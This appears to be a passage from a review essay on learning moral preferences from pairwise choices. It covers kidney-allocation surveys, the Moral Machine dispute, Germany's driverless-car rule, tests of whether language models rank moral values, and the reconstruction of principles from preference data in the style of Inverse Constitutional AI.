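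These percentages make people look more consistent than they are. They measure how often a person departs from their own more common answer, so they can't exceed 50 per cent, and somebody who flipped a coin every time would score only 34 to 38 per cent over six to ten answers. A person who departs from their usual answer 20 per cent of the time would contradict themselves 32 per cent of the time when shown the same pair twice.

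Even so, changed answers don't show that weights have changed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person with constant weights picks the higher-scoring patient 80 per cent of the time when the score difference is about 1.4, and 99 per cent when it is 4.6. Keswani and colleagues argue that the inconsistency is more than random noise because it was greater when people found a pair difficult, used more features or took longer. But noise would produce at least the link with difficulty, since it changes answers more often when the scores are close.

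A better test of whether weights change is to compare models fitted to different sessions. Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each person's answers in each session and measured how often two sessions' models agreed on 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance agreement. The models would disagree somewhat even for someone whose weights never changed, because 60 answers determine eight weights only roughly. But that error should not depend on the time between sessions, and agreement fell as the gap grew, with a correlation of −0.12. This suggests that people's weights drift slightly over days.

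### Effects on prediction

Keswani and colleagues tested how instability affects a fitted model by splitting participants at the median on two measures of stability. One was how consistently they answered the repeated pairs, and the other was how well the models fitted to their answers agreed from one session to the next. The two measures usually matched, with 147 people stable on both and 153 unstable on both. A neural network that used the Bradley-Terry choice rule and learned from one person's answers at a time had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, a small language model trained on everybody's answers together, but GPT-2 predicted every group less well.

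Part of the 16-point gap follows from how the researchers grouped people by stability, since no model can predict both answers of a person who answers the same question in two ways. Another test shows the effect of time more clearly. The researchers trained a model on one session and tracked its errors through the later ones. For the least stable group, the errors clearly grew in three of four such tests. For models trained on the first session, the researchers' regression implies that errors rose by about 4 points between the start and end of the remaining sessions, compared with about 2 for the most stable group. Over the week or so that the study lasted, most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from inconsistency that was present from the start.

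### Reflection or fatigue

Participants who answered the repeated pairs consistently relied more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and wanted to save effort, in which case a designer should trust their early answers, which they gave while considering everything. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that we can't tell which from choices alone, because choices don't include people's reasons for changing.

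People simplified from one session to the next, which is some evidence against tiredness as the cause. Each session took about 22 minutes, so tiredness should build up within a session and be gone two days later, whereas a change of mind should carry over. People may still have grown bored with the whole task. Response times are less informative. The people who were unstable on both measures answered faster than those who were inconsistent only on the repeated pairs, which might suggest carelessness, but across all participants, longer deliberation went with slightly less consistent answers.

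Asking people about their weights doesn't settle whether those weights are stable either. After the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them and ranked the features. Keswani and colleagues compared these reports with Shapley values, which divide a fitted model's predictions among its features. The people with the most consistent answers gave ratings that differed most from the Shapley values, because they rated many features as important although their choices depended on few. This difference between groups was barely statistically significant, and there was no such difference in the rankings.

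These people may have been wrong about themselves, or a feature they cared about may have looked unimportant because a stronger one usually determined their choice, as can happen with average marginal effects.

### When people would rather not choose

People who are forced to choose between two options will give an answer even when they have no preference. If they picked at random, their answers would cancel out and do limited harm. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people do pick at random by asking two groups the same 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. Sixty people had to choose a patient, and 62 others could also say "flip a coin".

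In the forced group, 83 per cent of answers favoured the more popular patient in each pair. In the other group, 30 per cent of answers were for the coin. Discarding those answers gives 89 per cent for the more popular patient, and splitting them equally between the patients gives 77 per cent, so neither method reproduces the forced result. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who wanted a coin would have chosen the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time when forced, so they tended to prefer that patient but did not want to act on the preference.

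The clearest case is a choice between two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when that was an option. A model fitted to the forced choices gives the fourth drink a weight, and a tie-breaking algorithm based on it would then favour the lighter drinker every time, although most participants thought the extra drink should not decide who gets the kidney.

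People may hesitate because the options are too similar, because neither is good enough, because both are good, or because each has advantages the other lacks. McElfresh and colleagues turned each reason into a model that scores the three possible answers (patient A, patient B or a coin flip) and makes the probability of each answer proportional to e raised to its score. In the "too similar" model, the score for choosing A is patient A's score minus patient B's, the score for choosing B is the negative of that, and the score for the coin is a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a difference of 0.3 gives probabilities of 36 per cent for A, 20 for B and 44 for the coin, while a difference of 2 gives 81, 1 and 18.

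They fitted the models to 20 answers from each of 106 people who had used the coin at least once, then tested them on another 20 answers from each person. The "too similar" model predicted best for 29 people. For 22 others, the best was a model in which people hesitate between two good options, and for 30 it was a neural network. Twenty test answers are too few to establish why any one person hesitates, but the variation across people is evidence against the usual assumption that people are undecided only when the options are nearly equal.

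McElfresh and colleagues also report that two indecision models beat ordinary logistic regression on forced answers. The comparison may be unfair because they restricted the weights to between −1 and 1. Both models double the effect of any difference in scores, so under that restriction they can describe more consistent choices than logistic regression can. The indecision models without this doubling did no better than logistic regression.

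### Indifference and conflict

A single score difference can't distinguish a choice that hardly matters from one that matters a great deal on both sides. Flanigan and Si therefore keep separate tallies of the evidence for each option. If the two tallies add up to less than a threshold, the person is indifferent. If they add up to more, but the difference between them is small compared with the sum, the person is in conflict. Suppose the first threshold is 0.25 and conflict means a difference below a quarter of the sum:

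| Who or what to save | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Difference | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An old sandwich or a plastic bag | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | Indifference |
| 1,000 strangers or one's mother | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| Five strangers or one stranger | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 | Decided |

A utility model treats the first two cases identically.

Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts of the twenty kidney interviews for signs of indecision, such as hedging, self-correction and statements that a choice was hard. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and eight participants showed signs on two or more of the three pairs. One participant said of a choice, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The count probably overstates indecision, because it includes going back and forth between the patients, which people also do when they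 think aloud on the way to a firm answer.

Their simulations suggest that forcing undecided people to answer distorts the fitted weights more than it harms decisions based on them. The simulated people had five weights and, when undecided, either flipped a coin, went by their most important feature, or favoured whoever resembled them. The error in the fitted weights was between 14 and 24 per cent of the largest possible error. A rule using those weights lost on average only 0.5 to 2.6 per cent of the benefit at stake in a decision, though it could lose between 17 and 39 per cent in the worst single decision. Forced comparisons may therefore be good enough for routine allocation but still give a misleading account of what somebody values.

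Letting the simulated people report indecision also made learning faster. An ordinary answer shows only which side has more evidence, whereas "I can't decide" means the two sides nearly balance, which confines the weights to a narrow range. In one setting, the total error in the weights, which can be at most 2, fell to 0.014 after 100 questions. It was 0.16 when people had to choose and did so exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and 0.34 when the learner discarded undecided answers. Asking people whether they were indifferent or in conflict barely helped.

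The simulated people skipped a dilemma only when they were undecided, but real survey participants may also skip one to avoid thinking about it. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's participants skipped dilemmas more or less often depending on the instructions, so a learner that treats each skip as a sign that the evidence was closely balanced would partly be measuring the effect of the instructions.

### Priorities that no single case reveals

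Even a decisive person with constant weights may care about something that single cases leave out. Flanigan and Si give the example of someone who cares mostly about equal shares and slightly about family. Suppose she has to set a rule for two goods, each of which can go to her brother or to a stranger. She gives equal shares a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1:

| Rule | Equal shares | Family | Weighted total |
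| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both goods to her brother | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One good each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both goods to the stranger | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

A researcher asks a woman whether her brother or a stranger should get the first of two goods. Equality favours whichever of them won't get the second good, and by the same amount in either case. The question doesn't say who will get the second, so if she gives both possibilities the same importance, they cancel out. Her slight concern for family then makes her lean towards her brother, and she does the same when the researcher asks about the second good.

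A model fitted to these answers assigns all the weight to family. The resulting rule gives both goods to her brother and scores 0.10 by her own standards, when 0.95 was possible. The rule would be the same even if her actual weight on family were 0.01.

A priority can also affect someone's choices in a way that the learner misreads. Suppose she has no concern for family and thinks that her brother should get 55 per cent of the goods and the stranger 45, perhaps because his need is a little greater. The best available rule is then to give them one good each. But giving the stranger both goods would be further from her target than giving her brother both, so she has slightly more reason to prevent the first outcome. She therefore leans towards her brother in each case, and a learner using a standard model would again conclude that he should get both goods.

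These results depend on how people fill in what the question leaves out. Flanigan and Si assume that people consider all the ways the rule might treat other cases and favour none of them. Someone who imagines that her brother has already had his share would answer differently. A researcher can supply the missing information. At 412 Food Rescue, one of the eight features was the number of donations a recipient had received in three months, so participants could express a concern for equal shares in a single comparison. This works only if the researcher thought of that priority beforehand. Flanigan and Si suggest first asking people to state their priorities in words, then using comparisons only to estimate the weights.

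### Choosing the next question

Because people tire of answering questions, some researchers use active learning, in which an algorithm picks each question based on the earlier answers. It typically picks pairs for which it can't yet predict the person's choice, since those are the most informative. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated how this method performs when the assumptions about stable weights are false.

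Some simulated people changed their weights after 10, 20 or 30 of 50 questions. With five features, a Bayesian version of active learning recovered well. Even after a complete change of weights, it was again more accurate than random questioning within 20 questions on average. With ten features and a complete change, it did no better than random questioning and sometimes did worse. Both methods had outdated answers, but active learning also used them to choose its next questions, so it kept testing distinctions that no longer mattered.

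Bayesian active learning kept its advantage even at high levels of noise when the noise affected only the comparison of two scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model, but lost it at nearly every level when the weights themselves fluctuated around an average from one question to the next. The advantage also shrank when people used rules that a weighted sum can't express, such as thresholds, or relied on features the researcher had left out.

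Flanigan and Si found that letting people report indecision made learning faster, but they used actively chosen questions and simulated people whose weights never changed. The gain could therefore be smaller for people like the least stable kidney participants.

### Whether language models rank values at all

Researchers also use pairwise comparisons to find out which values a language model prioritizes. The choices form a ranking only if they are transitive, meaning that they never form a cycle such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They gave five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. The descriptions covered seven principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, at six levels of severity. Each pair appeared in both orders,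 so there were twelve sets of 21 comparisons per model and 60 sets in all.

Instead of sampling answers, they read off the probability that each model assigned to the reply "1" or "2". They then checked every set against three standards:

| Standard | Sets that met it |
| --- | --- |
| One ranking agrees with every choice at least half the time | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking agrees with every choice at least 90 per cent of the time | 8 of 60 |
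| The probabilities could come from switching between several rankings | 13 of 60 |

Wasson and colleagues describe the orderings as weak and unstable. Still, 36 is far more than chance would produce, since only about one set in 400 would meet the first standard if coin flips decided each of the 21 pairs. The effect of order is a more serious problem. In 26 of 30 comparisons between a set and its reversed version, the ranking changed or one of the two had no consistent ranking. In one case, reversing the pairs moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad. If the principles always appeared in the same sequence, a tendency to pick the first option could even create a ranking.

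GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the first standard in ten of its twelve sets and the second in six. All five models answered with reasoning switched off because the method requires the probability of an immediate reply. The results may therefore not hold for models that reason before they answer.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all twelve sets, four of the five models met both the first and third standards. All four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people do. Yet for three of them, the averaged ranking matched none of the twelve sets. Earlier research found that people's moral judgements are transitive by similar standards. But researchers can't read a person's probabilities directly, so they estimate them by pooling repeated answers, which could also make people look more orderly than they are.

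## Who chooses the features, and what the choice decides

Somebody who thinks that a patient's small children should count can't express this in a survey that never mentions children. The researcher settled the matter before she answered. This suggests a general argument about fixed-feature models, whose features researchers choose in advance:

1. The model can give weight only to features on its list.
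2. Researchers fix the list, and the coding of each feature, before anybody answers.
3. So whoever wrote the list has already settled part of the moral conclusion.

The first step is true of the model but not of the people who answer. A consideration missing from the list can affect the weight estimated for another, as the dislike of profiting from pain did in the shock experiment, especially if people infer the missing consideration from a listed feature.

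The second step is too strong, because researchers can add features to a model after collecting the answers, although they can't add facts that participants never saw. Criminals and doctors, for example, did not belong to any of the Moral Machine's nine attributes. Awad and colleagues included them mostly to make the dilemmas less repetitive, but Agrawal and colleagues later gave criminals a feature of their own.

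The conclusion holds better for leaving features out than for including them. Omitting a feature fixes its reported weight at zero, while the weight of an included feature still has to be estimated and may turn out to be close to zero. The point about inclusion assumes that mentioning a feature doesn't itself lead people to use it.

### A penalty for being old

Suppose people choosing between two kidney patients care only about how many years of life each would gain, with a weight of 0.1 per year. The older patient would gain 20 fewer years and therefore scores 2 points lower, so 88 per cent of people choose the younger one. If the survey states the years gained, and these vary from pair to pair, the model recovers the weight of 0.1.

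Now suppose that the survey gives only the patients' ages. Participants work out for themselves that the older patient has less to gain, and they choose as before. The model reports a penalty of 2 for being old. This looks like prejudice against old people, although none of the participants had any. The model also makes bad predictions when an older patient would gain as much as a younger one, or more:

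| Years the older patient would gain | People who would choose the older patient | Prediction from age alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 fewer than the younger | 12% | 12% |
| The same | 50% | 12% |
| 5 more than the younger | 62% | 12% |

Held-out accuracy wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the held-out choices come from the same survey and also leave out the years gained.

Something similar may have happened in the kidney study by Freedman and colleagues. In the open survey that supplied its features, eight people said that a patient's "expected future", meaning life expectancy and quality of life after surgery, ought to count. The researchers dropped this category because so few people had mentioned it, and kept age. In their three-weight model, being 70 instead of 30 multiplies a patient's score by 0.089, a penalty of 2.4 on the logistic scale. People who cared only about years gained,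 and gave each year a weight of 0.1, would produce this penalty if they expected the older patient to gain 24 fewer years. Other participants may have thought that a 70-year-old has already had a fair share of life. The two reasons have different implications for a 70-year-old in unusually good health, but we can't tell from the survey answers how much each one mattered.

Some surveys have the opposite gap and omit a feature that participants may care about. Keswani and colleagues reproduce a comparison from Boerstler and colleagues' study that describes patients by weekly working hours, years of life gained, elderly dependants and years spent waiting, but doesn't give their ages. A participant who wants to favour younger patients because they are young could treat a large gain in years as a sign of youth, and the model would then overstate the weight the participant gives to years gained.

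Listing both age and years gained helps only if they vary separately. If every older patient in a survey gains exactly 20 fewer years than the younger one, a weight of 0.1 per year with no penalty for age fits the answers as well as a weight of 0.05 per year with an age penalty of 1. To separate the effects of age and years gained, a researcher has to include some old patients who would gain more years than young ones. Such patients are unusual, so participants may not believe the description, or may assume that the young patient has an illness not mentioned in the survey.

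How a feature is coded can matter as much as which features are included. Freedman and colleagues described every patient as either 30 or 70 years old, so an exchange that used their estimate would have to decide how to apply it to other ages. If the exchange spread the age penalty evenly over the forty years, the penalty would be about 0.06 per year, and the model would predict that 53 per cent of people would choose a patient of 49 over one of 51. If it instead coded everybody under 50 as young and everybody else as old, the model would predict 92 per cent.

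### Questions that invite people to use a feature

Visitors to the Moral Machine saw men on one side and women on the other and chose which group should die. They were not asked whether a person's sex should matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this format can't properly detect a wish to treat people equally.

Researchers asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how driverless cars should be programmed, with one question for each of eight Moral Machine attributes. About half had to choose between two answers, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The rest could also answer that the car should treat the lives of men and women equally. On that question, 87.7 per cent of those forced to choose saved the women, but 97.9 per cent of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

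A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the forced answers would assign a weight of about 2 to being a woman, as large as the penalty for age in the example above. Yet almost nobody wanted the car to consider sex. Visitors to the Moral Machine showed a much weaker preference, sparing the women in about 55 per cent of dilemmas that set women against men. Both the samples and the questions differed. Moral Machine visitors could also base their choices on the signal or the car's course, while Bigman and Gray's participants had only sex to go on.

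The 97.9 per cent may be slightly too high. Bigman and Gray excluded 647 people who failed attention checks, and one check asked whether equal treatment had been among the options. People who overlooked that option could not have chosen it, and they were also likely to fail the check. But this can't explain most of such a large difference.

In another of their studies, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car won 89.9 per cent of the votes, but the question grouped all the personal features together, so somebody who wanted cars to favour children but not executives could not vote for that.

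### The reply from the Moral Machine's authors

In their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out that the two outcomes in every Moral Machine dilemma differed in at least two respects, so visitors who thought age should not count could ignore it and decide on another basis. If millions had done so, age would have ranked last among the nine attributes instead of near the top. Awad and colleagues conceded that visitors could not explicitly say that age should not count.

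They also objected that the third answer, "treat equally", mentioned no deaths, whereas the other two described killing somebody. They argued that describing the third answer as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately would be just as accurate.

Bigman and Gray had foreseen this objection. In another study, they offered 843 Americans a third answer in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and social status (84.7). But Awad and colleagues noted that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The new wording may not explain the whole drop, because these participants came from Mechanical Turk, while the earlier samples were chosen to resemble the national populations.

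Awad and colleagues then analysed how visitors had corrected the summary of their priorities. Visitors did this by moving a slider for each attribute, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among 585,531 visitors who moved at least one slider, the most common position was the midpoint for sex, fitness, staying on course, and pedestrians against passengers, but not for saving humans, more lives, the young or people who cross legally. Social status was the only attribute on which the slider positions clearly differed from the choices. Visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas, but most often set the slider to equal treatment. Awad and colleagues think these visitors would probably be unhappy if cars acted on their choices.

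The sliders are not neutral either. Visitors were correcting an estimate based on their own forced choices, which probably made them choose equality less often, just as Bigman and Gray's first wording probably made participants choose it more often. The two methods still agree that most people do not want sex, fitness or status to count. The remaining dispute is mainly about age and, to some extent, lawful crossing. In Bigman and Gray's reworded study, 53.1 per cent of participants preferred to save the law-abiding.

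A later study brought the two sides closer together. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "treat equally" is too vague for a car to follow. If the car is heading for a woman and could hit a man instead, ignoring their sex doesn't determine what it should do. It could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between men and women from one accident to the next. All three rules are impartial in that personal features don't influence the decision, but they lead to different deaths. Staying on course always kills whoever is in the way, which some people would not call equal treatment.

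Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people three dilemmas, each with three versions of the third answer, one for each rule. Averaged over the rules, these were the results:

| Dilemma | Chose the impartial rule |
| --- | --- |
| A man or a woman | 89.5% |
| A doctor or a homeless person | 73.5% |
| A child or an elderly person | 41.2% |

Support also varied by rule, from 76 per cent for staying on course to 67 for random choice and 61 for alternation. The sample was small, but most participants chose to save the child even when they had an impartial alternative. This supports Awad and colleagues on age, while the result for sex supports Bigman and Gray. The middle row is harder to interpret because it depends on coding. People who save the doctor may be responding to status or thinking of the patients the doctor could treat.

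### The German rule

The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) ruled out distinctions by age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. The transport minister appointed its fourteen members, who included lawyers, philosophers, an auxiliary bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the German automobile club and the federation of consumer organizations.

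The commission drew on a ruling of Germany's constitutional court that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat them as mere instruments. But it thought manufacturers might be justified in programming cars to injure as few people as possible, if this lowered the risk to every road user equally. Nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be, so everybody benefits from such a rule, as they do from vaccination. The members could not agree on whether a car may choose the course that kills the fewest people when several are already in danger.

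A rule that favours the young would fail the commission's test, since it lowers the risk to one group by raising the risk to another. Its supporters could answer that everyone who is old was once young, so the rule treats people alike over a lifetime. But people who are already old when the cars arrive would face the higher risk without having had the lower risk when they were young.

Germany wrote the ban into law in 2021. The government's bill, published as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), forbids an autonomous car to weight human lives by personal characteristics when it can't avoid endangering somebody. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) point out in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* that the act does not define these characteristics. Somebody therefore still has to decide which features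 the ban covers. For example, it is unclear whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from somebody who is obeying the law. Bigman and Gray classed lawfulness as a personal feature, along with age and gender, but the commission's list of examples doesn't mention it.

Banning a feature may also fail to remove its influence. Old people are more likely than young adults to die when a car hits them, so a car that minimizes expected deaths could protect the old more often without recording anybody's age, if it could detect frailty or something correlated with it. It is also unclear from the wording whether this would break the rule against distinguishing by physical constitution.

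### Leaving a feature out or refusing to use it

A researcher who thinks age should not affect who gets a kidney can leave it out of the survey, or can include it, estimate its weight, and then drop that weight from the allocation rule. These two methods can produce different rules.

Suppose people give a weight of 0.1 to each year of life gained and a weight of −1 to being old, and old patients typically gain 20 fewer years than young ones. If the survey shows years gained but not age, participants may assume that a patient with 20 fewer years to gain is old. If they do, they favour the other patient by 3 points, 2 for the years and 1 for age, and the fitted weight is 0.15 per year. This weight includes the preference about age that the researcher wanted to exclude. If the survey shows both features and varies them separately, the fitted weights are 0.1 per year and −1 for age, and the researcher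 can discard the age weight.

Measuring a feature can also reveal a conflict. Awad and colleagues could find the gap between visitors' choices and their stated views on social status only because the dilemmas included status.

Researchers also have reasons to leave some features out. Bigman and Gray imagine a Moral Machine that forces visitors to choose between black and white people. The combined answers might reveal a racial bias, but that would not mean people want self-driving cars to act on it. Publishing a weight for race could also make the bias look like a legitimate preference, and someone else might then use it. When a feature clearly ought not to count, a researcher may reasonably leave it out to avoid this risk, even if including it would give cleaner estimates of the other weights.

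Neither method makes the rule neutral between ages. Even after the researcher discards the penalty for age, an old patient who would gain 20 fewer years of life than a younger one still scores 2 points lower. Some people would call this a sensible use of scarce kidneys, and others indirect age discrimination. The researcher can't use the survey to decide between these views without asking respondents about that question directly.

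### Ways of choosing the list

Researchers have several ways to decide which features to include:

| Source of the features | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | They know which facts are relevant and measurable | They may miss what other people care about |
| Open survey | The public can name things researchers did not think of | It favours whatever comes to mind first |
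| Interviews | People can explain why and when a feature matters | Few people take part, and their lists differ |
| Law | It is public and binding | It mostly says what to leave out |
| Errors of a fitted model | They can reveal features that people used without saying so | They can't reveal facts missing from the dilemmas |

The open kidney survey shows the weakness of counting mentions. Expected future had eight supporters and one opponent, the same ratio as age, but only age made the list, because it had ten times as many supporters. Freedman and colleagues warn that the counts reflect what occurred to people during the survey. Nine participants named criminal record as something that should count, but the researchers think as many as 30 might have accepted it if asked directly. A second survey that asked people to approve or reject every feature named in the first would separate how readily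 people think of a feature from how widely they accept it.

Interviews make it easier to notice missing features. Keswani and colleagues interviewed twenty people about kidney allocation. Six participants were unsure of their decisions, and some said that more information about the patients might change their minds. A researcher could ask what information they wanted and add it to the next survey. But the participants disagreed about which features were relevant, so a single list would leave out a feature that mattered to some or include one that others rejected.

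The choice of features depends partly on whom researchers consult. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which kidney specialists prioritized patients' health and preferred to leave social considerations to policymakers. In other studies, patients and transplant recipients named both medical features and demographic ones such as age. A panel of specialists could therefore produce a list that omits patients' concerns, and those concerns would then receive no weight.

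No single method is enough for choosing the features. Open surveys and interviews are better for collecting candidate features, and experts are better for checking whether hospitals or cars can measure them. The law can rule some out, and a fitted model's errors can show where the coding fails. Researchers can also ask a language model to propose features, though somebody still has to decide which to accept.

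### The case for a fixed list

Choosing the features is a moral decision, and making it openly lets others check and challenge it. Bigman and Gray could challenge the use of gender and status because the Moral Machine's attributes were public. A regulator can check whether an allocation formula contains age, but it is much harder to tell whether a committee considered age in private or a neural network relied on it when working from photographs. A fixed list can also exclude considerations that influence people but should not, such as a patient's race, which most participants in the open kidney survey did not consider acceptable.

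These advantages depend on what researchers disclose. A published list shows which features can receive weight, but not which ones the researchers rejected or which listed features may be proxies for something else. Freedman and colleagues published the categories they dropped and the number of people who had named each one, so we know that life expectancy was a candidate and that the penalty for being 70 may partly measure it.

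## Principles written in ordinary language instead of weights

Researchers can show a language model a set of cases with people's verdicts and ask it for principles that would account for those verdicts. A principle is a statement in ordinary language about which options to prefer, such as "prefer the patient who has waited longer". Researchers don't have to choose features in advance or code the cases as numbers, so the model can use anything in the case descriptions, though not facts the descriptions leave out.

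### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this process backwards. They start with pairs of texts and people's choices between them, and look for the short list of principles that best enables a language model to reproduce those choices. Their method has five stages:

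1. Propose. A language model looks at one pair at a time, along with the choice, and suggests several principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Group. An algorithm groups principles with similar meanings and keeps one from each group at random.
3. Test. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and records whether it favours the first text, favours the second or is irrelevant.
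4. Select. The algorithm drops principles that do more harm than good or that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of correct votes minus the number of incorrect ones, and keeps the top few.
5. Predict. A language model receives the finished list and chooses between the texts in new pairs.

A principle's rank depends on how widely it applies as well as how reliable it is. A principle that applies to 100 pairs and gets 60 right scores 20, ahead of one that applies to 20 pairs and gets 19 right. Testing and selection matter more than the other stages. When Findeis and colleagues removed them, accuracy fell on every dataset they tried.

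Findeis and colleagues built the method for preferences between chatbot answers. Language models already predict these preferences well without a list of principles, so a high score with a list is weak evidence that the list helped. The researchers therefore reversed all the choices in one dataset. Without a list, GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed choices. With principles learned from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66 per cent of reversed choices it had not seen. The principles clearly changed its verdicts, but reversing GPT-4o's usual answer every time would have scored 73 per cent. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same principles.

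### Many explanations for the same choices

Several reasons could explain a visitor's click in the Moral Machine, and a language model that proposes principles from people's choices faces the same problem. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two replies politely ask what this means. The annotator preferred the longer one, writing that the shorter one seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. Given only this choice, a language model might infer that people like detail.

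Testing a principle on many pairs rules out some wrong guesses, but very different lists of principles can still predict choices equally well. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had two language models each derive a list from the same conversations. One list included expressing understanding of the user's concern, and the other included giving practical advice on cash flow. The lists predicted 65.7 and 66.0 per cent of new choices.

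Some principles hardly generalize. *Inverse Constitutional AI* derives each candidate principle from a single pair, so, as *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) points out, much depends on the model's ability to generalize from one example. Clifford and colleagues selected principles without the 10 per cent minimum, and in one of their lists the median principle applied to about two of the 520 training pairs. It predicted both correctly but applied to none of the 128 test pairs.

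Bell and colleagues address this by deriving principles from the reasons annotators wrote down. They also add principles from a survey about how AI should behave. Participants preferred the resulting list to one made by the original method and considered it more morally grounded. The comparison can't show how much the written reasons helped, because the new list also drew on the survey. People may also like a list that explains their choices badly, and they may construct their reasons after choosing.

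### Closer to moral cases

Findeis and colleagues tested their method only on choices between texts. Some of their data come from conversations about controversial topics, but the people in them were judging a chatbot's answers rather than what somebody ought to do. The most closely related work on moral judgement uses only parts of the method.

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, asked 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral about actions in 300 short scenarios. In one, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night, and 59 per cent supported him. An algorithm then grouped scenarios that involved the same kind of action and received similar answers. A language model described what the scenarios in each group had in common, and a fitted model assigned weights to those descriptions. This method predicted the majority's answer about 60 per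 cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for language models that answered directly. Guessing among the three answers would score 33 per cent, so the comparison mainly shows that the direct method failed with the three open models tested.

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), one language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a description of the values behind them. A second model, trained on other people's ratings, uses the description to predict the person's other ratings. On the four largest datasets, including one of moral judgements, the descriptions kept over 70 per cent of the useful information in the ratings. But each "rater" in the moral dataset appears to be one of about 4,000 values, not a person. If so, that test gives little evidence of how well the method works for somebody whose own values conflict.

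*Are You the A-hole?* (2026) handles conflicts between moral considerations with explicit rules for combining them. It uses a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model extracts moral features from the comments, and a logic program combines them into a verdict. Anyone can inspect the rules, but someone has to choose them.

### When two principles conflict

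Suppose a language model reads people's choices between kidney patients and produces this list:

- Prefer the patient who would gain more years of life.
- Prefer the patient who has waited longer.

Patient A would gain ten more years of life than patient B, but B has waited two years longer. The first principle favours A and the second favours B, so a majority count gives a tie. If we rank the principles and put years of life first, A wins however long B has waited. A language model would choose one patient, but nothing on the list would explain its choice.

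Clifford and colleagues separate three easily confused jobs. A discoverer proposes the principles. An annotator applies each principle to each case and records a vote for one option, a vote for the other, or "not applicable". An executor produces the final verdict. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, language models do all three jobs, so a successful prediction may be due as much to the executor as to the principles.

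To measure the executor's influence, Clifford and colleagues used three datasets of chatbot preferences and six language models, which gave 18 combinations. They typically selected 30 principles for each and compared several executors. One was a language-model judge that read the whole list and the two texts. Another was a majority vote among the principles. A third, the priority vote, followed whichever applicable principle had been most accurate in training. The last two were a decision tree and a collection of many small trees, both trained on the votes. These are the average results on new pairs:

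| Executor | Accuracy, original principles (%) | Accuracy, refined principles (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language-model judge | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 |
| Many small trees | 61.3 | 64.6 |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote agreed on only 73 per cent of pairs. Random choices would agree on 50 per cent, so the same written list left much undecided.

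Clifford and colleagues attribute this to the list not specifying how to combine the principles, but that is probably only part of the explanation. The majority vote uses the annotator's recorded votes, whereas the judge reads the principles and the texts afresh. Even when one model applied the same principle to the same pair twice and found it relevant both times, its two votes matched only about 80 per cent of the time. Some disagreement would therefore remain even if the list included a complete rule for resolving conflicts. A cleaner test would give the judge the recorded votes and ask it only to combine them.

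Overfitting explains part of the difference in accuracy. Clifford and colleagues had picked the principles that made the majority vote most accurate on the training pairs, and its accuracy fell from 69.5 per cent on those pairs to 60.7. In a separate comparison, they picked principles by how well each did on its own, and the judge's lead shrank from 3.0 points to 1.4.

### What the judge brings to the list

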